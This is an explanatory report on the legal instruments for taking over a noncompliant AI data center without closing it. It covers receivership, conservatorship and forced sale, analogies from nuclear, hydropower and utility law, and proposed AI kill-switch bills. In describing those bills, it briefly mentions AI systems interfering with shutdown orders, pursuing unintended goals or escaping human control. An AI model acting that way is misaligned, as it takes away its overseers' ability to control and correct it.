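# Taking Control of a Noncompliant AI Data Center: Receivership, Conservatorship and Forced Transfer

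## What it means to take control of a data center without closing it

A data center is an industrial site that houses many computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. In an AI data center, most of the computers carry AI chips, specialised processors that train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). A government can set conditions on such a site through a licence, permit, export rule or court order. If the operator breaks them, the bluntest response is to close the site. The alternative is to keep it running under a new owner or a manager whom a court or agency appoints.

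Several legal instruments exist for taking control of other kinds of business without closing them. No government is known to have used one on an AI data center in response to safety violations by its operator, so arguments for and against trying it rely on analogies with banks, water companies, refineries and prisons.

### The legal instruments

Receivership puts a firm or an asset under an appointed person, the receiver, who preserves, runs, sells or liquidates it for those with claims on it. Outside banking, a US court usually appoints the receiver. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Real Estate Receivership Act*, a model statute for the US states, the receiver is the court's agent. A lender may nominate someone, but the judge need not accept the nomination. The receiver can run the property in the ordinary course of business but needs the court's approval for anything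 larger, such as selling it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Receivership Act*, anyone who holds the property must hand it over on the receiver's demand, and the court may punish a refusal as contempt unless there is a genuine dispute about the right to it. Banks have their own regime, in which a regulator can appoint the receiver without a hearing and the receiver's general task is to liquidate the bank (Carpenter and Contino 2023, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*).

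A conservator keeps the firm running and tries to restore it, while the owners keep their title. The best-known conservatorships are those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies that their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took over in September 2008. As conservator, FHFA has the powers of the companies' management, boards and shareholders. But according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency delegated daily operation back to the boards and managers and reserved certain decisions for itself, including any increase in risk limits, the pay of senior executives, and settlements or mergers above $50 million. A conservator of a data center could likewise leave the engineers in their jobs and reserve decisions such as the approval of large training runs.

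Special administration is the British procedure for companies that provide an essential service. A court appoints an administrator, who keeps the service going until someone rescues the company or it passes to new owners. The UK government says in a fact sheet on its Water (Special Measures) Bill that this is not nationalisation, because ministers neither own nor manage the company. The procedure exists because ordinary insolvency law does not ensure that the service continues. *Special administration regime for the electricity and gas sector*, a note on the Northern Irish version, explains that an ordinary receiver or administrator must seek the best price for the company's assets, which for an energy network might mean ceasing to operate it.

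In a trusteeship, the owner keeps the company, but the government controls its shares or decisions for a limited period. In September 2022 the German economics ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, trustee of two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The Bundesnetzagentur (2022) announced that the original owner could no longer issue instructions and that the trustee could act to keep the business running. The time limit can be loose. In February 2026 the ministry extended the trusteeship for as long as its legal conditions hold, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*.

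A forced sale, or compelled divestiture, replaces the owner. The authority orders the owner to sell a business or an asset, usually to a buyer the authority approves. Contracts can create a similar power, called a step-in right, which lets a lender, a customer or an authority take over operation when a stated event occurs.

| Instrument | Who appoints or orders | Who holds title | Who runs the site | How it ends |
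|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivership | A court; for banks, a regulator | The owner, until the receiver sells (a bank's receiver succeeds to its title) | The receiver, often through existing staff | Sale, liquidation or return to the owner |
| Conservatorship | A regulator | Shareholders keep their shares but lose their powers | The conservator, who may delegate to existing managers | Return to the owners, or receivership; no fixed term |
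| Special administration | A court, on the government's application | The company | The administrator, as an officer of the court | Rescue, or transfer to new owners |
| Trusteeship | A ministry | The original owner | The company's managers, under the trustee | The order lapses or the ministry lifts it |
| Forced sale | A legislature, an agency or a court | The seller until closing, then the buyer | Usually the seller until closing, then the buyer | Transfer to the buyer |

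### Layers and parties

All of these instruments leave open exactly what the newcomer controls, which in a data center is seldom everything. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) divides a data center into supporting infrastructure, hardware, and the digital resources that users consume. One company may hold all three. A colocation provider holds only the infrastructure, and its customers install their own machines there. A cloud provider owns machines, in its own building or a colocation provider's, and rents out their capacity online to customers who usually do not know where the machines are.

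A takeover calls for a finer division of the data center into layers. The lowest layer is the land and the building. The next is power, which includes the supply contract, the substation, the batteries that cover short outages and the diesel generators that start if an outage lasts more than a couple of minutes. Then comes cooling, which has to run continuously because heat degrades hardware and can start fires. Most operators keep their machine rooms between 18 and 27°C. Above these layers are the AI chips and the network that connects them to one another and to the internet.

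The remaining layers are software and data. The control plane is the software that assigns work, identities and permissions across a cloud provider's machines, and it often runs from outside the site. The tenants' workloads, such as training new models and serving finished ones to users, run under its direction. The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

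The parties do not match the layers one to one. The owner holds title to the site, the operator runs it day to day, and tenants rent its computing capacity. Lenders finance the project, a leasing company may own the chips, and a utility supplies the electricity. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* that bank funding depends on predictable revenue from customers, so lenders care who the tenants are.

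An imaginary 100-megawatt data center, here called the example site, shows how this works. It draws about as much power as a medium-sized city. It belongs to a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one project and borrow against it. A cloud company runs the site, one large AI developer rents most of the capacity, and several smaller customers share the rest. This arrangement resembles a pattern that Pilz and Heim describe, in which a cloud provider operates in someone else's building.

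If a court appoints a receiver over the special-purpose vehicle, the receivership property under the Illinois statute is the vehicle's property that the order describes. The receiver therefore gets the building, the vehicle's rights under its contracts and any chips it owns, but not chips that belong to the cloud company or a lessor. That may be enough to lock the doors or cut the power, but stopping one training run while sparing the smaller customers requires the control plane, which belongs to the cloud company and may run from another state. The Illinois act lets a receiver ask another state's court for a parallel appointment over property there. An order against the cloud company would reach the control plane but leave the building with the landlord.

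Neither order secures the AI developer's models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that an authority can keep people away from hardware because it is physical, whereas trained models are easy to share and hard to restrict. Even a receiver who controls every chip on the site may not have the only copy of the weights.

Control of a single layer is common. The first German order covered only the voting rights from the shares in the two Rosneft subsidiaries, according to Redeker Sellner Dahs' *Redeker defends trusteeship over German Rosneft subsidiaries for Federal Government*, an account by the law firm that acted for the government. Those subsidiaries held shares in the Schwedt refinery, so the trustee was two steps removed from the plant.

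Two data center operators in Malaysia changed or dropped a tenant, and no official took control of their facilities. Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, replaced Megaspeed, a cloud company the United States suspected of smuggling chips, with another cloud provider, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). In November 2026 Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). DayOne, the other operator, then told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit that rented 18 megawatts from it, according to Reuters' *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

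### Firms that cannot pay and firms that will not comply

Lawmakers wrote most takeover law for firms that cannot pay their debts. The owners of such a firm have little left to defend, the lenders want someone to take charge, and success is fairly easy to measure. A noncompliant data center operator, by contrast, may be profitable and up to date on its debts but unwilling to obey. Lenders who are paid on time have no reason to ask for a receiver and some reason to oppose one. The shareholders have a valuable business to protect and the money to litigate. They could argue that the takeover is a taking, which is a government seizure or use of private property for which the US Constitution requires just compensation.

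Statutes list misconduct as well as insolvency as grounds for taking control of a company. An Illinois court may appoint a receiver in an action against a company if the acts of those in control are "illegal, oppressive, or fraudulent" or, separately, if the company is insolvent. Carpenter and Contino record that American bank regulators may take control of a bank that wilfully violates a final cease-and-desist order or refuses to submit to inspection. British water law has what lawyers call the performance ground, which Greenberg Traurig's *Changes to the special administration regime for UK water companies* describes as a breach of the company's principal duties serious enough to make it inappropriate for the company to keep its licence.

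Noncompliance alone can also be grounds for receivership. The US Department of Justice (2011) relied on a test that did not consider solvency when it asked a court to put Golden Grove, a prison in the US Virgin Islands, under a receiver. It called receivership an extraordinary remedy, available only where defendants are "unwilling or unable" to comply with the court's orders.

The legal ground for appointing a receiver or conservator does not determine what that person should do next. The Congressional Research Service (2016) noted that the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has two powers, one to make the company sound and solvent and the other to carry on its business and preserve its assets. The two can conflict, as in the Service's example of a conservatorship imposed for a violation of law. If a data center's breach is a training run that its licence forbids, carrying on the business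 would continue the breach, but the site may lose its largest customer if the run stops. A rich operator is also already sound and solvent, so an order against it would need some other condition for ending, perhaps a passed inspection or the departure of particular managers.

Funding is the only part of a takeover that is easier when the operator is solvent. The UK government expects that it may have to fund the special administration of a failed water company and recover the cost afterwards, whereas a court could order that the manager's costs be paid from a solvent operator's revenue.

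### Why an authority might keep the site running

Closing a data center is quick and needs no replacement manager, but it can harm customers who have broken no rule. Avoiding that harm is much of the case for a takeover. Pilz and Heim put the losses from even minor interruptions at a large cloud provider at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. They add that developers typically use the same clusters to train and serve models, so an authority that switches off a site to stop a training run may also cut off the users of a finished product.

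Closure also interrupts work in progress. A developer that loses thousands of linked chips partway through a training run must find a comparable cluster elsewhere and resume from its last saved copy, if it has access to one. The chips also lose value during a closure. Each new generation does more computation for the same energy, so a chip that sits idle through a year of litigation is worth less when it returns to use. That loss falls on whoever owns the chips or lent against them, which may not be the party that broke the rules.

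The comparison with utilities is weaker than it looks. The UK government defends special administration by arguing that the public service would probably stop without it, and a household cannot get its water from another network. Data center customers can sometimes move, if other sites have suitable chips to spare. If the authority objects to the AI developer's work itself, preserving that work has no benefit. A takeover seems most worthwhile when the manager can stop the offending work and keep the rest going, which requires access to the control plane as well as the building.

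### Arguing without a precedent

No direct precedent exists, so each kind of evidence covers only part of the question. Statutes establish which powers an authority has and on what grounds, but not whether those powers would work at an AI data center. Economic argument can indicate whose behaviour the threat of a takeover might change, and in which direction, though rarely by how much. Bank failures provide real statistics on cost and speed. However, a bank's assets are mostly contracts, which a buyer can absorb over a weekend and which need no physical upkeep. Histories of refineries and factories are closer comparisons because someone had to keep physical plant working under new control, but there are few of them and they arose from unusual emergencies. Failed or seized hosting companies ran similar machines, though most failed or were seized because of debt or crime rather than a broken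 safety condition. A manager can learn from engineering data how often hardware fails and what upkeep it needs, but not whether the engineers would stay. Court decisions show what judges have allowed, and when they made governments pay, in other industries.

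## Laws that let a government or court run or sell a licensed facility

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the closest existing law to what a government would need for a noncompliant AI data center. It lets the regulator revoke a plant's licence for breaking the rules and then run the plant. Hydropower law also allows a court to sell a facility. California law allows a receiver to take over a failing water company and provides for a successor that could replace the state's largest electricity utility. Each of these laws covers only one kind of facility, and the strongest appear never to have been used.

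### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Under section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, it may revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for operating the plant in a way the licence does not permit, or for breaking the commission's regulations, even if the owner is solvent. General administrative law normally requires the NRC to give written notice and a chance to comply before it starts revocation proceedings, but not if the violation was wilful or public safety demands faster action.

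Sections 188 and 186(c) then deal with running the plant. Section 108, in another part of the U.S. Code, needs no violation at all.

| Provision | When it applies | What the NRC may do | What it must pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 188 | The NRC has revoked the licence, and "public convenience and necessity" or the government's own nuclear production programme requires continued operation | Take possession and have the plant run for as long as it judges necessary, or until a new operating licence takes effect | Use of the plant |
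| Section 186(c) | The case is of "extreme importance" to national defence and security or to public health and safety | Recover nuclear material, or enter and run the plant, before the usual administrative procedure and court review | Use of the plant |
| Section 108 | Congress has declared a war or national emergency, and the NRC finds the step necessary to the common defence and security | Suspend licences, recover material, order a plant to operate, or enter and run it | Damage that the recovery or operation causes |

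An operator's misconduct justifies taking away its licence, but Section 188 allows the government to run the plant only after a separate finding that the public, or the government's production programme, needs the output. At the 100-megawatt example site, public need might be much harder to prove than misconduct, since some of the customers could move elsewhere.

The NRC must also consult the state or federal agency that has jurisdiction over the plant. The NRC can keep possession until a new operating licence takes effect, so Congress evidently expected that another operator might take over. But section 188 contains no procedure for finding one, and it does not specify who would staff the control room or whether the owner's employees and suppliers would have to cooperate.

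Section 186(c) is faster but more ambiguous. Its first sentence lets the NRC take back nuclear material "upon revocation of the license". The next sentence, which contains the power to enter and operate, does not repeat those words, so it could be read as allowing entry before revocation. That would matter a great deal in an emergency. The NRC (1989) read the section more narrowly in a written answer on whether it could make an unwilling licensee generate electricity, describing it as a power over a plant whose licence it had already revoked.

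In the same answer, dated 7 November 1989, the NRC stated that it had never exercised any of the three powers and that Congress had neither authorised nor appropriated money for the compensation. The NRC appears not to have used the powers since, but they remain in law. The rule that carries out section 108 was in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*. FindLaw's *Commission order for operation after revocation* reproduces the rule for section 188 as it stood in January 2025.

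The power may have gone unused because the threat is so serious that no operator has tested it. Or the NRC may be unable to carry it out, because it has no budget for compensation and regulates power stations rather than running them. The 1989 answer slightly supports the second explanation, at least on money. The statute is good evidence that Congress was willing to create such a power, but it doesn't show whether the power works.

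### Hydropower and the Edenville dam

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses most private hydropower dams in the United States. Section 26 of the Federal Power Act allows a forced sale when a licensee breaks the terms of its licence. At the request of FERC or the Secretary of the Army, the Attorney General can ask a federal district court to revoke the licence. A court that revokes the licence may sell all or part of the project, wind up the licensee's business there and distribute the proceeds to those entitled to them.

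The buyer takes over the licensee's rights and duties, along with whatever outstanding debts and liabilities the court considers fair. The federal government may buy the project, for no more than it would pay to take it over when the licence ended. Unlike section 188, section 26 provides a way to transfer the project to a permanent successor and a rule for which obligations that successor takes on. It does not provide for anyone to run the dam while the case is pending, although the court's general power to make further orders might cover this. No known sale has taken place under section 26.

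Section 16 of the same act lets the President temporarily take over a licensed project by written order when the safety of the United States requires it. The government must later return the project and pay a reasonable peacetime profit plus the cost of restoring the property, minus the value of any improvements useful to the licensee.

Section 31(b) also gives FERC a quicker option that involves no sale. FERC can revoke a licence itself if the licensee knowingly violates a compliance order after having a reasonable time to obey. It did this with the Edenville dam in Michigan.

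Boyce Hydro, a private company, had held the licence for the Edenville dam since 2004. The dam's spillways, which release floodwater, could pass only about half of the probable maximum flood, the largest flood that engineers consider reasonably possible at a site. According to FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018), the commission's staff had raised the problem with the previous owner in 1999 and then pressed Boyce for 14 years, during which Boyce repeatedly missed deadlines. FERC issued a compliance order in June 2017 and in November told Boyce to stop generating power, but a federal appeals court let generation resume in February 2018. FERC revoked the licence that September.

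The revocation order required Boyce to disable its generators within 15 days but required no change to the dam. FERC's jurisdiction ended, and the state of Michigan became responsible for regulating the dam's safety. Boyce kept the dam but lost the income from its electricity. It had warned FERC that it was relying on this income to pay for the repairs. FERC replied that Boyce had collected the income for years without making the repairs, and that Michigan had its own enforcement powers.

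The Edenville dam failed on 19 May 2020 after heavy rain, and the flood destroyed the Sanford dam downstream, which Boyce also owned. Nobody died, largely because a county emergency manager had ordered an early evacuation. FERC commissioned an independent inquiry, *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that revoking the licence "did not reduce the risks" and that every enforcement option FERC had would have made matters worse by cutting the owner's revenue.

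The change of regulator did not put anyone new in charge of the dam either. In April 2026 the Michigan Court of Claims found that the private owners had operational control at all times, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Court of Claims Dismisses Lawsuit Against State Over Edenville Dam Failure* (2026). In 2023 the state had won a judgment of nearly $120 million against the man in charge of the dam, but the owners had already filed for bankruptcy.

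Possible successors had come forward before FERC revoked the Edenville dam's licence. Two associations of lakeside residents asked FERC to wait until November 2018 while they looked into buying the dam, and the Saginaw Chippewa Tribe was also interested. In its *Order Denying Rehearing* (2019), FERC called a transfer speculative because nobody had offered a date or schedule for one, and it declined to wait any longer. The record therefore only partly supports the view that the dam failed because FERC revoked the licence with no competent successor available.

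The Four Lakes Task Force, a local body acting for the counties, eventually signed a $9.4 million agreement to buy all four of Boyce's dams. *Boyce Hydro Dam Chronology* (2020), published by Michigan's environment department (EGLE), dates the signing to 2 January 2020 and the planned closing to January 2022. The Edenville dam failed between those dates, and the Task Force got the properties only afterwards, through a settlement in condemnation proceedings. In 2018, Edenville lacked somebody with the money and authority to run the dam until a buyer was ready.

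Section 26 might have helped with the sale. The associations complained that revocation would leave a buyer to apply for a new licence, which they expected to be slow, expensive and off-putting to lenders. Under section 26, a buyer would instead have taken over Boyce's rights, but also its duty to enlarge the spillways. France and colleagues put the cost of that work at $5 million to $10 million, more than the revenue from Boyce's dams could support, so a court might have ordered a sale and found no bidder.

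It is less clear whether an interim manager would have saved the dam. France and colleagues attribute the failure to static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength, and not to water running over the top. The sand had been in the embankment since the 1920s, and nobody had recognised the danger. The inquiry found that public ownership many years earlier would almost certainly have prevented the failure, because a public owner could have paid for bigger spillways, which would have kept the lake from rising so far.

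But the dam failed only 20 months after the revocation. Boyce's last schedule for a single new spillway ran to November 2020, so a manager appointed on the day of revocation might still have been building it when the rain came. A manager could have repaired the gate hoists sooner. The gates opened only about seven feet during the flood, and opening them fully would have lowered the lake's peak by about a foot. The inquiry could not determine whether that would have prevented the failure.

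Edenville is therefore good evidence that taking away a licence and its income does not make a dangerous site safe if the same owner stays in possession. It is weaker evidence for taking over data centers. A dam holds back a lake even when its turbines are off, so someone has to look after it, but a forbidden training run stops when the power is cut. Whoever runs the data center also cannot control copies of the model weights held elsewhere.

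FERC has continued to end licences this way. In December 2025 it terminated the licence of the small Au Train project, also in Michigan, after years of safety violations and the licensee's financial collapse. The state will oversee the dam's decommissioning, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

### California's utility laws

California has legislated for both of the things Edenville lacked, an interim manager and a successor, though for different utilities.

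Under section 855 of California's Public Utilities Code, the California Public Utilities Commission may ask a court to appoint a receiver as interim manager of a water or sewer company. The commission must first hold a hearing and find that the company is unable or unwilling to serve its customers adequately, that its owners have abandoned it, or that it is unresponsive to the commission's rules or orders. The commission need not prove insolvency or revoke any authorization. The last ground is close to the situation of a data center operator that can pay its bills but refuses to comply. However, the typical target is a small local water system, which a receiver can learn to run far more easily than a large computing cluster.

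In June 2020 California enacted Senate Bill 350, which provides for a successor to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of wildfire claims. The successor, a nonprofit public benefit corporation called Golden State Energy, can acquire and run PG&E's system if the California Public Utilities Commission decides to revoke PG&E's certificate to operate. In May 2020 the commission had adopted a six-step enforcement process for PG&E. The first step is extra reporting, the fifth is the appointment of a receiver, and the last is a review of the certificate. In 2021 the commission placed PG&E on the first step because of its poor record of clearing trees near its riskiest power lines.

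Naming a successor in advance makes revocation more believable, because the regulator no longer has to choose between tolerating the operator and cutting off power. But Golden State Energy would still need PG&E's workforce, including its engineers, on its first day, and it would have to pay for the system. The model also suits a utility that has one territory and no rival. Data centers have many owners and technical designs, so a legislature would more plausibly approve several standby operators than create a single public one.

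### Emergency powers

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected the kind of seizure a president might order against a defiant data center without a statute to rely on. During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, to avert a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, so the mills' daily operations changed little.

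The Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. His power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the majority found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize property in labour disputes and decided against it. Two statutes did allow the President to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them. In an influential concurrence, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. *Youngstown* leaves room for seizing a data center under a suitable statute, but a court would first look for that statute.

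One of the two statutes was the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which included a power to requisition property until Congress let that power lapse in 1953. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes the three main parts that remain. Title I lets the president give certain contracts priority over others. Title III supports new production with loans and subsidies. Title VII contains various other powers, including gathering information and blocking foreign investments that threaten national security.

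Title I is the strongest part of the Defense Production Act, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's defence contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published the next day by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out what such an order could require.

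The safest use of Title I is to require a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's, which the government does routinely in defence procurement. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. That language is very broad, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals between military and civilian production.

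How far these broader powers go depends on whether the government is asking for a product that already exists. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause helped the government's case on this question. An order to retrain the model to remove its safety guardrails would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. By default, the regulations let companies refuse priority orders for things they do not supply. Forced retraining might also raise a free-speech claim, if courts treat training a model as expression.

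In this dispute the government wanted a company to relax its own safety limits, whereas the operator of a noncompliant data center would be resisting limits set by the government. The legal tools are the same, and neither Title I power lets the government put a new manager in charge. The company carries out the order itself, under threat of criminal penalties. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, President Trump used the act to order meat-processing plants to stay open, and their owners went on running them. Mehra argues that even this order went beyond the statute, because trouble in one part of the food industry did not threaten national defence.

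The DPA is also temporary. Congress last extended it through September 2026, so an order after that date would depend on a further renewal. Congress let it lapse in September 1990, and it was not in effect during the Gulf War.

### Which powers reach an AI data center

None of the licensing statutes lets a government or court run or sell an AI data center. The NRC can take possession of nuclear facilities, and a court acting under section 26 of the Federal Power Act can sell hydropower projects. If a data center had its own reactor, the NRC might in theory take over the reactor and control the site's electricity, but not its chips or software. California's receivership law covers water and sewer companies, and Golden State Energy exists only for PG&E.

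While the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, the government can use it to direct a data center's existing operator, but not to replace that operator. It could require the operator to run government computing jobs first. It might also try to allocate the site's capacity away from a forbidden training run, much as it once diverted aluminium from civilian factories. It would have to show that the allocation promotes the national defence, and a court might doubt that Congress meant a rationing power to be used to regulate safety. An operator that had already ignored its licence conditions might ignore the allocation order too, and the government could then prosecute it.

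Two older laws come closer to letting the government take physical possession. A surviving provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods for the armed forces from a plant and seize the plant if the company refuses. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. It is uncertain whether computing time counts as goods or whether a data center counts as a communication facility. Both laws also depend on military need or war, so a breach of safety conditions would not be enough to invoke either.

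General receivership law, such as the Illinois statute, is not limited to one industry and is probably the most usable takeover power over an American data center today. An agency cannot invoke it by order, because someone with the right to sue has to bring a case and persuade a judge.

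## Proposals for AI and the argument over incentives

Since 2024, lawmakers and policy groups have drafted several bills for dealing with dangerous AI. Nearly all of them would let a government stop a model or shut down a data center. The few plans that would have a public body run a data center apply only to companies that have run out of money. None would have a public body run the data center of a profitable operator that breaks safety rules.

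### Bills that would stop AI systems

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, published a model bill for legislators to adapt. It proposed a federal agency that would issue separate permits for the hardware, training, model weights and deployment of the riskiest systems. According to *RTFB*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading of the bill, the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and, during it, suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or order a general moratorium. A final clause allowed "any other actions" the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major security risk. An agency might argue that this covered appointing a manager. But the listed powers all restrain AI work, and courts often read a catch-all clause in light of the specific powers before it.

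The Center for AI Policy's second model bill exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and added minimum security standards for AI data centers. In its announcement of the bill, the Center (2025) described procedures for government intervention in an emergency, with compensation for innocent parties, but did not mention running a data center.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest AI models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case AI seems likely to surpass human abilities and become capable of escaping human control. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress recommendations,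 but the bill would not nationalise any company or give the Secretary power to take one over.

Two American bills from July 2026 would grant more detailed powers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could act after an AI system had, for example, caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interfered with an order to shut it down, or pursued goals its operator did not intend. The Secretary could order the company to cut off users or shut the system down, and could send inspectors to check compliance. A company that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court for "appropriate relief", which the bill does not define. A judge might conceivably appoint a receiver under those words, but the bill has no other provision for one.

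*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) puts the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of risk.

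The FRONTIER Act could also make a takeover harder. Federal officials, including the president, could limit work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. If a federal conservator stopped a training run for that reason, the action would have no legal force unless another statute expressly referred to this section of the act. The section might not block a takeover for an ordinary breach of licence conditions, because that would rest on a different ground.

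Both July bills target companies that develop models or offer them to others. At the example site, they would cover the AI developer that rents most of the capacity. They would not normally cover the special-purpose vehicle that owns the building, but a FRONTIER Act order would bind the owner if it knowingly helped the developer defy the order.

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons that Britain lacks "the sovereign capability to pull the plug", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). His amendment to a cybersecurity bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations letting a minister order a data center to shut down in an AI emergency. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have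 to take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming work.

If an operator broke these requirements, the minister or a person the minister designated could close the premises, switch off systems or "take any other action necessary" to control the risk. The designated person is the closest equivalent to an appointed manager in any of these bills. But the power is meant to control a danger, and the amendment does not require anyone to keep serving customers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

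| Proposal | Main target | What the government could do | Maximum fine for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Developers of the largest models | Test models and study options, including nationalisation | None stated; the minimum is $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Companies that offer large models to others | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | $20 million a day |
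| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Developers of frontier models | Suspend or restrict work on a model | $10 million per violation per day |
| Sobel amendment (2026) | Data center operators | Order a shutdown; close premises if the operator disobeys | Left to regulations |

Congress was not moving quickly to pass any of the American bills. In late September 2026, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

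A more precise stop order weakens the case for a takeover. A FRONTIER Act order could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access. An operator that obeyed it would stop the dangerous work and keep serving everyone else, which is most of what a takeover is meant to achieve. A new manager would be needed mainly when the operator refused to obey or could not be trusted to do so.

However, a narrow order can have broad effects. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers until 1 July. A court-appointed manager would have faced the same problem.

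### Plans for companies that have run out of money

The think tank New Consensus has published a detailed plan for running AI infrastructure under public control. The plan, *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, would have a council of agency heads designate technology companies whose failure would disrupt hospitals, banks or government. If a designated company was failing or likely to fail, a new federal corporation would place it in conservatorship, remove its management and keep its services going. A failed AI developer would become a public research institute. A failed cloud or data center company would become a public utility with regulated prices and cheaper capacity for universities and start-ups.

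Parts of the plan would help with a takeover for any reason. Designated companies would have to keep detailed technical documentation, deposit copies of their code with a third party and prepare to keep critical services running. The federal corporation could forbid a company to delete its model weights. The converted company could not carry out mass layoffs and could offer salaries linked to private-sector rates to keep its researchers.

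The price would be the current liquidation value of the company's tangible assets, plus the value of software and patents that have already earned revenue, minus its liabilities. The government would pay nothing for reputation or expected growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's buildings and chips cost $5 billion but would now sell for $2 billion, its proven software is worth $200 million, and it owes $1.9 billion. The price would be $300 million. If the company owed $2.5 billion, its shareholders would get nothing.

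This formula would be much harder to justify if it were applied to a profitable operator. Such a company might be worth $6 billion as a going concern because of its customer contracts, but the formula would exclude most of them. New Consensus defends a parallel scheme for banks by arguing that a failed bank's shares are already worthless, so the government takes nothing from its shareholders. That argument would not apply to a profitable data center, because its owners' shares would still have value.

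A tax on advanced AI chips and large training runs would help pay for the system. Designated companies would also pay premiums into a fund. Those with the most debt, the most dangerous models or the worst safety records would pay higher rates, but a bad safety record would not trigger a takeover.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that governments buy data centers. In a crash, smaller cloud companies and the special-purpose vehicles that own data centers might go bankrupt, and courts might auction their sites. Federal, state or local governments could buy these sites cheaply and use them to build a public cloud, a government-owned service that rents out computing power. Congress could authorize the national laboratories, which already run large computers for research, to acquire the sites. The paper warns government bidders not to push up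 the price.

Buying at auction avoids the legal fight over seizure because the sale goes through an ordinary bankruptcy. It also gives the site an experienced public operator. But the government has to wait for a bankruptcy, and a noncompliant operator may never go bankrupt. Congress could add safety breaches to the grounds for takeover in New Consensus's plan, or ask the national laboratories to stand by as temporary managers. With either change, the government would lose the low prices and willing sellers that make these plans look affordable.

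### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The broader political argument in 2026 was mostly about who should own AI companies. One bill would require certain AI companies to transfer half their equity to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

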